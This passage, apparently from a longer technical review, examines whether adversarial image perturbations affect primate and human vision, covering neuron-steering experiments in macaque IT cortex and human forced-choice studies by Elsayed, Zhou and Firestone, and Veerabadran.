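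This evidence is limited because nobody recorded from V1, the face patches are only part of IT, and the eye might still remove much fainter perturbations. The result for noise pictures provides no evidence either way. The network attack succeeded on the neural classifiers only 0.6% of the time, but it also failed on the networks, which classified noise as a face only when the perturbation's l2 size reached about 111.

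### A target direction in the responses of ten sites

Gaziv and colleagues set themselves a more exact task than making one category look like another. They wanted to move a group of IT sites by a prescribed pattern while leaving other recorded sites alone. Each experiment took two days:

1. On the first day, they showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs, twice each, and recorded from about ten sites that responded reliably.
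2. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet50 to those responses. They then chose a pattern of change and used projected gradient descent to alter a set of new photographs, usually 50, so as to produce it.
3. On the second day, they showed the original and altered photographs in random order, typically 40 times each.

The responses of n sites to a picture can be treated as a point in a space with n axes, one for each site. A perturbation moves the point by some vector Δ. The target is a direction in this space, written as a vector u of length 1. The researchers split the movement into two parts:

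intended change = Δ · u

unintended change = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

They measured both in units of σ, the standard deviation of responses to natural photographs, after rescaling the space so that the responses had the same spread in every direction.

For example, suppose there are two sites, A and B, and a perturbation raises A by 3σ and B by 1σ, so Δ is (3, 1). How good this result is depends on the target.

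| Target | Direction u | Intended change | Unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A only | (1, 0) | 3σ | 1σ |
| Raise both equally | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.8σ | 1.4σ |
| Raise B only | (0, 1) | 1σ | 3σ |

The attack maximised the predicted intended change and heavily penalised any predicted unintended change above a limit of 0.1σ to 0.5σ. With a limit of zero, the search found no perturbation that changed the target's activity at all, evidently because some sites' activity can't be changed without affecting other sites.

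### How well the steering worked

The team ran six experiments in three monkeys. In one experiment, they tried to raise the response of one site out of seven and keep the other six at their normal response. Across 50 photographs, the responses of three target sites rose by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while those of the other sites typically changed by close to zero.

| Target site | Natural range (spikes per second) | Average for perturbed photographs |
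|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 |

Sites 1 and 2 therefore fired more on average than for any of the original photographs. Site 3's firing was near the top of its range but still within it.

Four other experiments targeted combinations of sites, and each experiment had ten target directions. A direction could involve increasing activity at up to five of the ten sites together. The intended change was typically 2.7σ, about two and a half times the unintended change.

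That ratio makes the steering look more precise than it was, because the formula divides the unintended change by √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten sites. Without the division, the unintended change was about 3.2σ, slightly more than the intended change. For a typical picture, the responses moved at about 50 degrees to the target direction.

The unintended part of the change differed from picture to picture, so averaging over pictures cancelled some of it. In the two-site example, a change of (3, 1) for one picture and (3, −1) for the next averages to (3, 0), which is exactly on target. In the experiments, averaging raised the ratio to 4.9 and reduced the angle to about 31 degrees. A later brain area that added up IT activity over a second or two could therefore receive a change closer to the intended direction than any single picture produces.

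The choice of directions also helped. In three of the four experiments, the team chose from 637 directions the eight that the model predicted would be easiest and the two it predicted would be hardest. The average for randomly chosen directions could be lower.

The model ranked the directions well but overpredicted the size of the changes, often predicting changes of 4σ to 10σ. To find out why, the researchers replaced the monkey with units from the same network, so that only the mapping from network features to sites could be wrong. Even with as many training images as ImageNet provides, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times worse than predicted. Errors in the mapping could therefore explain much of the shortfall in the monkeys. A better model would probably steer the same sites further, so these results are a lower bound, as are Guo's single-site measurements.

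### Changing views and fixed perturbations

A person looking at a photograph moves their eyes several times a second, and each movement gives the retina a different image. A perturbation that works for only one view might lose its effect when the eyes move. Gaziv and colleagues used their model to look for a single perturbation that would push the sites in the target direction when added to any picture. The predicted effect fell to zero as they forced the perturbation to be the same for every picture. They didn't test fixed perturbations on the monkeys, but the prediction suggests that an attacker has to compute a new one for each view.

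They then tested whether a series of such perturbations could keep pushing in the same direction. They took 12 everyday scenes photographed with a phone and cut eight pieces from each, to imitate where an eye might land. Each piece had its own perturbation and appeared for about 180 ms, followed by a 20 ms gap, so a sequence lasted 1.6 seconds.

The team chose the logo of their university, MIT, as the target and divided it into 11 columns, each of which set a pattern of change across six sites. The logo was recognisable when they plotted the measured changes side by side. The intended change was 2.9σ, close to the 3.2σ they measured in a comparison with separate, randomly ordered pictures.

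Rapidly changing views alone therefore do not protect against perturbations. But the monkeys held their eyes still while the pictures changed, and the researchers knew every view in advance. Attacking an animal that looks around freely would require predicting its next view in time to compute a perturbation for that view.

### Standard models steer neurons less well

Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained network throughout. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested how much this choice matters. They recorded from face patches in two macaques and fitted two models, one built on a standard ResNet50 and the other on a robust version, to the responses to 800 photographs. For many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

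The team then selected the five most reliable sites and ten starting photographs. They used each model to make 11 versions of every photograph, designed to move a site's firing in even steps from below its response to the original photograph to above that response. The next day they showed these pictures to the monkey and measured how closely the firing matched the intended levels.

| Average correlation between planned and measured response | Robust model | Standard model |
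|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second monkey | 0.71 | 0.31 |

They also made pictures for which one model predicted strong firing and the other suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the real responses. The robust model's pictures emphasised the outlines of faces, while the standard model's pictures relied more on local texture such as hair and fur.

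The result holds beyond two models and one brain area. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version with five macaques, ten networks and recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT. Adversarially trained networks consistently gave the intended graded control in that study. According to Reznik and colleagues, a 2026 preprint by the same group, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, also found that adversarially trained models gave stronger control than non-robust ones.

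According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, the weaker models tend to make fine-grained changes that have less effect on neurons. This could mean that the visual system removes fine detail before it reaches the recorded sites, or that the detail reaches them but has little influence on their responses. Some of these models could still predict which pictures made by other models would drive a neuron, so they seem to contain the features the neuron uses, along with falsely weighted ones like those in the earlier voxel example.

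Each picture in this work targeted a single site, so none of it steered a population. The work also aimed to produce a wide range of firing, not to find the smallest possible change to the picture. Still, if Gaziv's team had used a standard network, they might have measured much weaker control and wrongly concluded that groups of IT neurons are hard to steer. Reznik and colleagues also caution that successful control can arise from a partial match between model and brain, and doesn't show that the two have the same category boundaries.

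### What ten sites reveal about the population

Averaging across neurons protects a readout only if perturbations disturb the neurons in unrelated ways. Gaziv's results show that an attacker can coordinate these disturbances, at least across a small group of neurons.

The size of the push also matters. Suppose half of a set of photographs show dogs and half show cats. Responses have a standard deviation of 1σ in every direction of the rescaled space, so the average response to dogs and the average response to cats can be at most 2σ apart. A push of 2.7σ from the dog average towards the cat average would go past the cat average. A later area that read only these ten sites would then probably mistake the dog for a cat, and averaging over the ten sites would not help.

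Nobody has pushed activity from one object's pattern to another's. The target directions were combinations of sites chosen without regard to what the sites respond to, and all of them required activity to rise. Changing a dog pattern into a cat pattern would normally require some sites to fire more and others less. The team's preliminary work suggested that lowering activity is harder, and the model predicted large differences between directions, so the direction that separates two objects might be one of the difficult ones.

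Ten sites are also a tiny sample of IT, which has about 10 million neurons. The measure of unintended change covers only the sites included in the attack, so it doesn't show how other neurons responded. If neurons with similar preferences responded in the same way, the perturbation changed something that IT as a whole represents. If they didn't, it exploited peculiarities of the chosen sites and would barely affect a readout of the whole population. An experiment could distinguish these cases by fitting the model to one group of sites and measuring the effect on a second group with similar preferences that the attack didn't target. That would take more reliable sites than Gaziv's team had.

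Population coding could also protect judgement without averaging. The perturbations pushed IT into patterns of activity that natural pictures rarely produce. A later area that had learned to use only the common patterns might disregard the unusual part of the response. This form of late correction would be compatible with the researchers' suggestion that many IT states correspond to one percept.

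That suggestion depends on the altered pictures looking the same as the originals, and the evidence that they do is weak. The researchers describe the changes as nearly imperceptible based on visual inspection, but they didn't test whether people or monkeys could tell the pictures apart. Their attack limited the unintended effect on neurons but not the change to the pixels. The results therefore can't be compared directly with Guo's, where people failed to detect changes with an l2 size of 1.

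Gaziv and colleagues leave measuring the monkeys' own judgements to future work. Monkeys can be trained to report such judgements. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which two macaques performed a recognition task while researchers electrically stimulated their high-level visual cortex at sites chosen with a model. But the current enters the cortex directly, bypassing the eye and early visual areas, so the experiment can't test whether those stages filter out perturbations in an image.

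Gaziv's method could add a useful control to the choice experiment outlined for Guo's perturbations. The experimenters would compare two perturbations of equal pixel size, both too small to detect. One would push IT along the direction that separates the two objects, and the other would push it equally far at right angles. If only the first changed the monkey's choices, this would indicate that IT's sensitivity affects the monkey's judgement.

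## Human judgements under brief viewing and forced choice

The monkeys in the steering experiments never reported what they saw, so the recordings can't show whether a perturbation that changes activity in the cortex also changes a decision. Elsayed and colleagues had tested people's decisions in 2018. They briefly flashed pictures with perturbations computed on artificial networks and had people choose between two answers.

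### Perturbations built to get past the eye

The team attacked ten networks at once because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. For the main comparison, they kept only perturbations that fooled all ten.

A simulated retina in front of each network blurred the picture more strongly away from its centre, where people had to look. The amount of blur was based on measurements of macaque vision. The gradient passed through this layer, so the attack gained nothing from fine detail near the edges, which the eye can't transmit. The perturbations were therefore designed to survive one form of early suppression, so their success doesn't show that ordinary perturbations would survive it. In later experiments, though, Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong benefit from the simulated retina.

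In each session, the 38 participants sorted pictures into two classes, using one of three pairs: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each picture was 14 degrees wide and appeared for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns, shown for 20 ms each, then masked it.

The perturbation limit was 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, large enough to notice on the screen. In a talk on the work, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) explained that such a brief display needed large perturbations, whereas networks usually fail at limits below 8.

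### A flipped control and a choice between two wrong answers

People saw clean pictures, pictures perturbed towards the other class in the pair, and control pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping the perturbation preserves its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture, and this almost completely disabled the attack on networks. A ResNet that was not used to create the perturbations classified 85% to 93% of the flipped controls correctly, depending on the pair, but only 9% to 13% of the adversarial pictures.

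The effect on people was much smaller. Veerabadran and colleagues, who published the same data again in 2023, estimate that adversarial pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped controls. That range may be too narrow, because the 38 people contributed 91 scores across the three pairs, and the test appears to treat each score as a separate person. The supplement by Elsayed and colleagues gives the number of people whose accuracy fell:

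| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on flipped controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The flipped control does not rule out errors caused by hiding part of the object. An adversarial perturbation might hide a spider's legs while its flipped version covers the background, which would raise errors even if the perturbation contained nothing snake-like.

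In one condition, both available answers were wrong, such as "cat" and "dog" for a perturbed aeroplane. The perturbation limit was 40. If the perturbation had no influence, people would choose its target half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of answers, and the bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so the perturbation must have carried some information about the target.

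One reviewer of the conference paper suggested that cats and dogs may look alike in a brief glimpse (NIPS, 2018). This resemblance could explain errors on clean pictures, but it would affect the flipped controls just as much, and it can't explain the bias on aeroplanes.

People might also have guessed deliberately, for example by pressing "dog" because they noticed a furry texture on an aeroplane and had no better answer. But Elsayed and colleagues found a significant bias only when people answered quickly, and deliberate guessing should take longer. This is at most weak evidence against deliberate guessing, since slow answers may come from pictures that gave little evidence either way.

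The bias shows that the visual system doesn't filter out all of a large, visible perturbation, since at least part of it affected people's decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of perturbations too faint to notice.

### The argument from viewing time to feedback

The mask was meant to limit feedback. By the time much of the feedback about the picture reaches the lower visual areas, they are already responding to the mask, so the brain should work more like the feedforward networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked. The mask doesn't eliminate feedback, because neighbouring areas can exchange signals within 63 ms.

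The researchers argued that the perturbations fooled people who saw the images briefly but not people with unlimited time. They inferred that feedback and lateral connections normally help protect human vision, which is a form of late correction. They also offered another explanation, that people with unlimited time are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but not to those computed on feedforward networks. Feedback might then explain why these perturbations don't transfer to people with unlimited time, without making people robust in the worst case.

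The contrast between brief and unlimited viewing rests on weak evidence. The 2018 experiment did not test a longer display. The researchers judged by inspection that people with more time would still see the original object, and invited readers to check the printed examples. They also surveyed 13 people about one picture, a spider perturbed towards "snake". Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake, but so did one of the four who briefly saw the clean version.

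Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog test online without a time limit. People made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of flipped controls. This 4.6-point difference is within the range estimated for brief viewing, although that range covers all three pairs and the participants were different. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may have obscured details people needed. The difference persisted with unlimited time, although it should have disappeared if feedback normally cancels the effect.

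### Short displays also weaken the evidence for the object

Even if the effect did shrink with longer viewing, feedback wouldn't be the only possible reason. A short display gives the viewer less evidence about the true object, so even a small influence from the perturbation can decide the answer.

Suppose a viewer adds up noisy evidence for as long as the picture is visible, without any feedback. As with the spike counts in Kim and colleagues' relay, the evidence grows faster than the noise, and the ratio of evidence to noise doubles when the viewing time quadruples. Suppose also that this ratio is 1 for a flipped control shown for 63 ms, and that the adversarial perturbation cancels a fifth of the evidence at every viewing time.

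| Viewing time | Errors on flipped control | Errors on adversarial picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 ms | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 points |
| 252 ms | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.2 points |
| About 1 second | 0.003% | 0.07% | 0.07 points |

After a second of viewing, the perturbation has almost no effect on errors, even though nothing has filtered or corrected it. It still cancels a fifth of the evidence, but the remaining four fifths are now more than enough for a correct judgement.

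Longer viewing can also help people recognize objects when there is no adversarial perturbation to correct. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes a test in which 24 people saw objects for 40 or 150 ms and then again without a time limit. They looked for two seconds on average the second time, and the task became very easy, though feedback may also have contributed to the improvement.

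Experimenters could distinguish between the explanations by varying the viewing time when people choose between two wrong answers. With the numbers above, and an aeroplane that resembles a cat and a dog equally, simple accumulation predicts that people choose the target 58% of the time at 63 ms and 79% after a second, whereas late correction predicts that the rate will fall towards 50% with longer viewing. A NIPS reviewer asked how people would perform with different time limits, but Elsayed and colleagues showed these pictures only briefly. The 2023 experiments found a bias with unlimited viewing and much smaller perturbations, though in a different task.

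Gaziv and colleagues showed people images perturbed using robust networks and varied the viewing time. The perturbations disrupted people's answers about equally from 100 to 800 ms. No mask followed the images, so feedback in the visual system could continue even after the shortest display. Still, longer viewing did little to help people recover the original category.

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) reports that adding feedback to a convolutional network made it more robust, including when combined with adversarial training. In Kim and colleagues' model, however, feedback added almost no robustness on photographs. Human vision may use feedback to correct errors late in processing, but the human experiments with brief displays don't establish that it does.

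### Guessing which label a machine gave

The other large body of behavioural evidence comes from a task without time pressure. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess its answers. About 1,800 people took part online in eight experiments, which used five sets of images:

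- **Patterned fooling images.** An evolutionary algorithm produced shapes and textures that a network classified as familiar objects. A round golden blob, for example, became a "bagel".
- **Static fooling images.** These look like coloured television static, but a network recognised objects such as a robin in them.
- **Perturbed digits.** Changes to as many as 14% of the pixels made a network misread handwritten numbers.
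- **Photographs with a noisy patch.** The patch sat in a corner and left the main object uncovered.
- **Three-dimensional objects.** A changed surface texture made a network classify an orange as a power drill, for example, from several angles.

Only the digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects are perturbed versions of things people can identify. The fooling images don't start from a recognisable object, so a filter has no original to restore.

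Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people, and the share of images, for which agreement with the machine was above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated the average agreement from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Images and choice offered | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
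| Patterned; machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned; machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned; 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned; 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static; match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits; any digit except the original | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
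| Photographs with a patch; two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects; two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance in every experiment, including the one that asked people to name the image themselves rather than predict a machine's answer. But the first two columns make the agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing produces one match on average. The original analysis counted everyone with at least two matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that people guessing at random would score about 45% by this measure, because 26% would get two or more matches and half of the 37% with exactly one would also count. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half the images.

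A 2019 blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, reanalysed the first experiment, counting only people and images whose agreement was statistically distinguishable from chance. The share of people fell from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of images from 94% to 85.4%. Most people still met this stricter criterion, so the agreement is real, but it varies more than it appeared to in the original figures.

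The agreement also came disproportionately from certain images. A picture classified as a chain-link fence looked like one, and a picture classified as a computer keyboard contained repeated rectangles. For 21 of the 48 patterned images, agreement was at or below chance when people chose from all the labels. But Zhou and Firestone found the machine's label among people's five most popular choices for 63% of images, compared with about 10% by chance. People could often narrow down the possibilities without choosing the machine's label.

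### Educated guessing and the choice of answers

Dujmović and colleagues call this educated guessing, meaning that people rule out labels that clash with an obvious colour or shape, then guess among the rest. To test the idea, they showed people ten of the patterned images with four possible labels each. One group chose between the network's label and three random ones. The other group chose between the network's label and three wrong ones that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives.

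Average agreement with the network was 49.8% when the alternative labels were random and 28.5% when they were similar, where chance was 25%. Educated guessing accounts for both numbers, because someone who can rule out two of the three alternatives will pick the network's label half the time, and someone who can't rule out any will pick it a quarter of the time. The network, by contrast, was over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.

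Four further experiments, each with about 200 people, changed the images:

- For each of the same ten categories, the researchers compared the fooling images that people had rated most and least like the category. Agreement was well above chance for the first group and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both.
- With ten possible labels, people agreed with the network on about 26% of images made to fool networks trained on photographs. For static images made to fool a digit classifier, agreement was at chance.
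- The team generated new static images by following a network's gradient. When people had to choose which of three matched a category, they performed at chance, and no single image did significantly better.
- The team also tested 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified in the same way. Agreement was above chance with random alternatives but below it with similar-looking ones.

These experiments show how much the result depends on the materials, but some of the researchers' choices favoured low agreement. They selected the least typical images because other people had already judged them a poor match, and for the last experiment they removed images that looked like genuine examples of the category. The figures therefore don't give a general rate of agreement between people and machines.

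The task with static images in the original study may also have favoured people who worked by elimination. All eight images stayed available on every trial, so people could rule out the ones they remembered choosing. Zhou and Firestone found that accuracy rose over the eight trials and suggested that people were learning to decipher such images, but elimination could produce the same rise for anyone who recognised a few of them.

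### What visible images can reveal about filtering

People's agreement with a machine is weak evidence that their visual system failed to filter out an adversarial signal, because the patterns were plainly visible and people could study them for as long as they liked. The patches in the photographs sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target. With the digits, people knew they couldn't choose the original digit and had to work out what else the altered one resembled, which they could do while still seeing the original clearly. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one.

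Disagreement between people and networks is no better as evidence for a filter. People could see the static that networks confidently labelled, so the visual system had not filtered it out, but they found nothing in it that resembled the category. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore", which is the reading that people and networks use different features.

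The two groups disagree about how much depends on visual acuity. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could pick out the target of a very faint perturbation, such as the famous one that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. They suggest that the limits of the eye and early visual system may explain this, which would count as early suppression. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity can't be the main explanation for the difference between people and networks, because networks also fail after obvious changes in an object's colour or pose. This is a good argument against acuity as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out early suppression of faint perturbations.

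The panda example can't settle the question either. The perturbation is smaller than one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so an ordinary image file can't store it and a standard monitor can't display it. People may fail to see the gibbon because the perturbation never reached their eyes.

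## Human judgements with unlimited viewing and very small perturbations

The 2018 experiments used large perturbations and brief displays because people who see an object clearly usually name it correctly. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues tested much fainter perturbations on people who could look for as long as they liked. They showed two versions of one picture side by side, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like slightly more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

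### Predominant and subordinate signals

The researchers call the object in the photograph the predominant signal and the perturbation the subordinate signal. Both may influence a person's judgement, but in a naming task the object determines the answer almost every time, so a small influence from the perturbation does not show in the answers. In networks, the perturbation often determines the answer.

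When someone compares two versions of the same picture, the object in it doesn't favour either version. Suppose an omelette counts −10 towards "cat" in a person's visual system, a perturbation towards "cat" adds 0.1, and a perturbation towards "truck" subtracts 0.1. The person will call both pictures an omelette, because −9.9 and −10.1 are both far too low for "cat". But when the person is asked which picture is more cat-like, the −10 cancels out, leaving a difference of 0.2 that comes entirely from the perturbations. Noise in the visual system will often outweigh such a small difference, but over thousands of trials the choices should lean towards the picture perturbed towards "cat".

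Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper is the brief-viewing test from 2018, which weakened the predominant signal by showing the picture for only a moment. People may have made some errors because the perturbation covered details in the picture. The effect persisted in the untimed version, which fits this explanation because looking longer would not reveal the covered details.

### How the researchers made the faint perturbations

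For Experiments 2 to 4, the team attacked six accurate ImageNet networks together, with perturbation limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, so the l2 size was at most 3.5 for the smallest limit and 27.8 for the largest. Guo and colleagues warn that above an l2 size of 20, an experimenter could simply paste in the target. Only the largest limit allows perturbations of that size.

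ImageNet has 120 classes for dog breeds but none for "dog", so the team grouped its classes into everyday categories. The score for a category c was

S(c) = log Σ exp(sᵢ) − log Σ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ are the network's raw scores for the classes inside the category and sⱼ are those for all the other classes. This is the logarithm of the odds that the picture belongs to the category. If the dog breeds together have a probability of 0.9, for example, the odds are 9 to 1 and the score is 2.2.

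The researchers could not control how far each person sat from the screen or how large the picture appeared. They therefore computed perturbations that still worked on average when they rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its width or shifted it by up to a quarter of its width.

This probably made the perturbations coarser than usual. A picture 256 pixels wide can hold patterns of up to 128 cycles per image, but only up to 64 when shrunk to half that width. Shrinking it would remove a perturbation made only of patterns between 64 and 128 cycles, but could preserve one between 28 and 56 cycles, the band people use to recognise objects in noise. The results may therefore overstate how much an ordinary attack on a single network would influence people.

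### Three experiments with different controls

Each person worked through 96 pairs at their own pace, plus eight easy catch trials, such as choosing between unaltered images of a dog and a cat. The task ended early for anyone who failed one catch trial (two in Experiment 4), and the researchers discarded their data.

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 389 | 396 | 389 |
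| Original picture | A cat | Not a cat | Neither a cat nor a truck |
| First version | Perturbed to look more like a cat to networks | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "cat" |
| Second version | Perturbed to look less like a cat | Same perturbation, flipped left to right | Perturbed towards "truck" |
| Question | Which is more cat-like? | Which is more cat-like? | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks, more truck-like? |
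| Choices that followed the perturbation | 53% to 55% | 55% to 57% | 55% to 57% |

The table uses cats as an example target, but Experiments 2 and 3 also used dogs, birds and bottles, and Experiment 4 also used sheep or chair, dog or bottle, and elephant or clock. The last row gives 95% confidence intervals averaged over targets and perturbation sizes. The bias was above chance for every target in every experiment, and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

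The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, because people can easily say which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. Its weakness is that a perturbation could make a cat look more or less cat-like by sharpening or blurring the picture, without adding anything specific to cats.

In Experiment 3, the two versions contain the same perturbation in different positions, so its strength and texture are identical. This is a stricter control than the upside-down control in Experiment 1, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But a perturbation can be more visible in one position than in another. The researchers found that the adversarial versions looked more distorted than the flipped ones, although people's choices in the main task did not follow the distortion.

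Experiment 4 deals with both problems by asking opposite questions about the same pair of pictures. If the sharper picture is the one perturbed towards "cat", someone who always picks the sharper picture will choose in line with the perturbation when asked about cats and against it when asked about trucks, which averages out to 50%. Only a preference that changes with the question can raise the average. However, asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat makes little sense, so people may have interpreted the question in different ways.

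Experiment 4 is also limited because all four of its pairs set an animal against a manufactured object. A person who associates curves and fur with animals, and straight edges with objects, could make the choice the perturbation favours without responding to anything specific to cats. A test of "cat" against "dog" would show how specific the influence is. The 2018 experiment included such a test, with aeroplanes perturbed towards one or the other, but its perturbations were much larger than any used in these experiments.

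The team also checked whether the largest perturbations simply depicted the target. When people classified single pictures directly, they made few errors even at a limit of 16, so the original object remained recognisable. People were also no more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as textures added to a plain sky, than to less conspicuous ones.

### Choices that feel arbitrary

Most people probably miss a 2/255 perturbation when they see an image on its own. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether bird photographs had been altered. They did poorly on the smallest perturbations but identified most at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The two larger sizes that Veerabadran's team used were therefore probably visible to many participants.

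A side-by-side display makes differences easier to find. Two versions that each stay within 2 steps of the original can differ from each other by up to 4 steps. People also viewed the pictures on their own screens without a time limit, so some may have looked closely enough to spot a difference.

Even so, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The researchers point out that people often use perceptual signals too weak to be aware of, and suggest that some brain activity may register "a hint of cat" in a picture of a vase.

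The team asked people to rely on their own perception, but also told them their answers would be compared with a machine's. With larger perturbations, someone could have noticed a texture and worked out which answer a machine would give. Dujmović and colleagues described this kind of educated guessing for fooling images. It is harder when the perturbation limit is 2.

### What 52% means

At a limit of 2, people's choices in Experiment 4 matched the perturbation on 52% of trials. For a network not used to make the perturbations, the figure was 85.3% on the same kind of two-way choice. Both were tested with a transfer attack, so the comparison is fairer than one with a white-box attack on the network.

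The effect is small, at two percentage points above chance, but it is unlikely to be luck. If the trials were evenly divided among the four perturbation sizes, each person made 24 choices at this size, or about 9,300 across the whole group. If everyone had guessed randomly, the average of that many choices would typically differ from chance by about half a percentage point. Experiments 2 and 3 also found a reliable bias at this size.

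It would be wrong to conclude that the perturbations fooled 2% of people. The 52% is a share of choices, and half of all choices would match the perturbation even if everyone guessed. If 4% of people always followed the perturbation and the other 96% guessed, the result would be

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 50% = 52%

The same average would arise if every person had a 52% chance of following the perturbation on every trial, or if 4% of the picture pairs swayed everybody and the rest had no effect. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the result in Experiment 4, which counts against the extreme form of the second possibility. Twenty-four choices are too few to show whether a particular person was influenced, because a guesser's score typically varies by 10 percentage points either way.

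A small perturbation can slightly bias how people compare images while they still identify the object correctly. People who chose the more cat-like omelette still saw an omelette. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, by Gaziv and colleagues, likewise reports that people's category judgements stay highly stable under small perturbations made with standard networks.

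Veerabadran and colleagues mention inattention as a minor reason for the weak human effect, since people who don't look at the pictures will be right half the time. Inattention can't explain much of the gap, though. For inattention alone to reduce a rate of 85.3% to 52%, people would have to ignore the pictures on about 94% of trials, and the catch trials would have exposed most of these people.

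The researchers give more weight to differences in what people and networks learn. People see a richer world than a collection of photographs and use vision for many purposes besides classification. They also represent objects in three dimensions, and their visual cortex has feedback connections that standard networks lack. Of these differences, only the feedback resembles a mechanism for late correction, while the others would change which features people rely on.

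### Why the result rules out complete filtering but allows attenuation

If the visual system had removed these perturbations completely, people would have followed them on 50% of trials. Some of the signal must therefore have reached the parts of the brain that make the decision. Kim and colleagues' strict claim that the adversarial signal probably never reaches the cortex is wrong for this set of perturbations. Later feedback didn't completely remove their effect either, even though people had all the time they needed for it to work.

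The visual system could still filter out most of a perturbation. Suppose each choice depends on how much more cat-like one picture seems than the other, plus normally distributed random noise. A rate of 52% then means the perturbations contribute a difference of 0.05 standard deviations of the noise. The network's 85.3% corresponds to 1.05 standard deviations, about 21 times as much. This comparison is only illustrative, because a network's answers vary between pictures but not between repeated showings of the same picture.

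There are several ways to get from 1.05 to 0.05. Let g be the share of the signal that survives early vision and w the weight that later areas give it, with both equal to 1 for the network. If the noise is the same, the human result requires

g × w ≈ 0.05

If the eye removes 95% of the signal and the cortex fully uses what remains, then g = 0.05 and w = 1, which is strong early suppression. If the whole signal reaches the cortex but is hardly used, then g = 1 and w = 0.05, which is the different-features reading with a weight that is small rather than zero. Partial late correction would also lower w. People's choices depend only on the product of g and w, so choices alone can't separate these cases.

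The effect of perturbation size gives some evidence about the kind of filter. If a fixed share of the signal gets through, doubling the perturbation should double its contribution. Starting from a contribution of 0.05 at a limit of 2, the model predicts that people follow the perturbation on 52%, 54%, 58% and 66% of trials at the four sizes, an average of about 57%. The measured average in Experiment 4 was 55% to 57%, so the fixed-share assumption is roughly right, or slightly overestimates the effect at the larger sizes.

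A filter that erases everything below some threshold, as in the sparse coding example with two units, would produce no bias until the perturbation exceeded that threshold. Judgements were biased even at the smallest perturbation size, so any such threshold must be below that size for at least some pictures.

Pictures that influenced networks more also tended to influence people more. Each experiment used about 1,500 picture pairs, and the correlations between human bias and the bias of a network not used in the attack were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. Random variation must have weakened these correlations, because each pair received only about 24 judgements. The correlations support the view that people respond to some of the same image features as networks. This fits the idea that human vision gives those features a low weight better than the idea that meaningless noise leaks through by accident.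 But the same correlations could appear if the eye had weakened the signal.

### Perturbations from self-attention and convolutional networks

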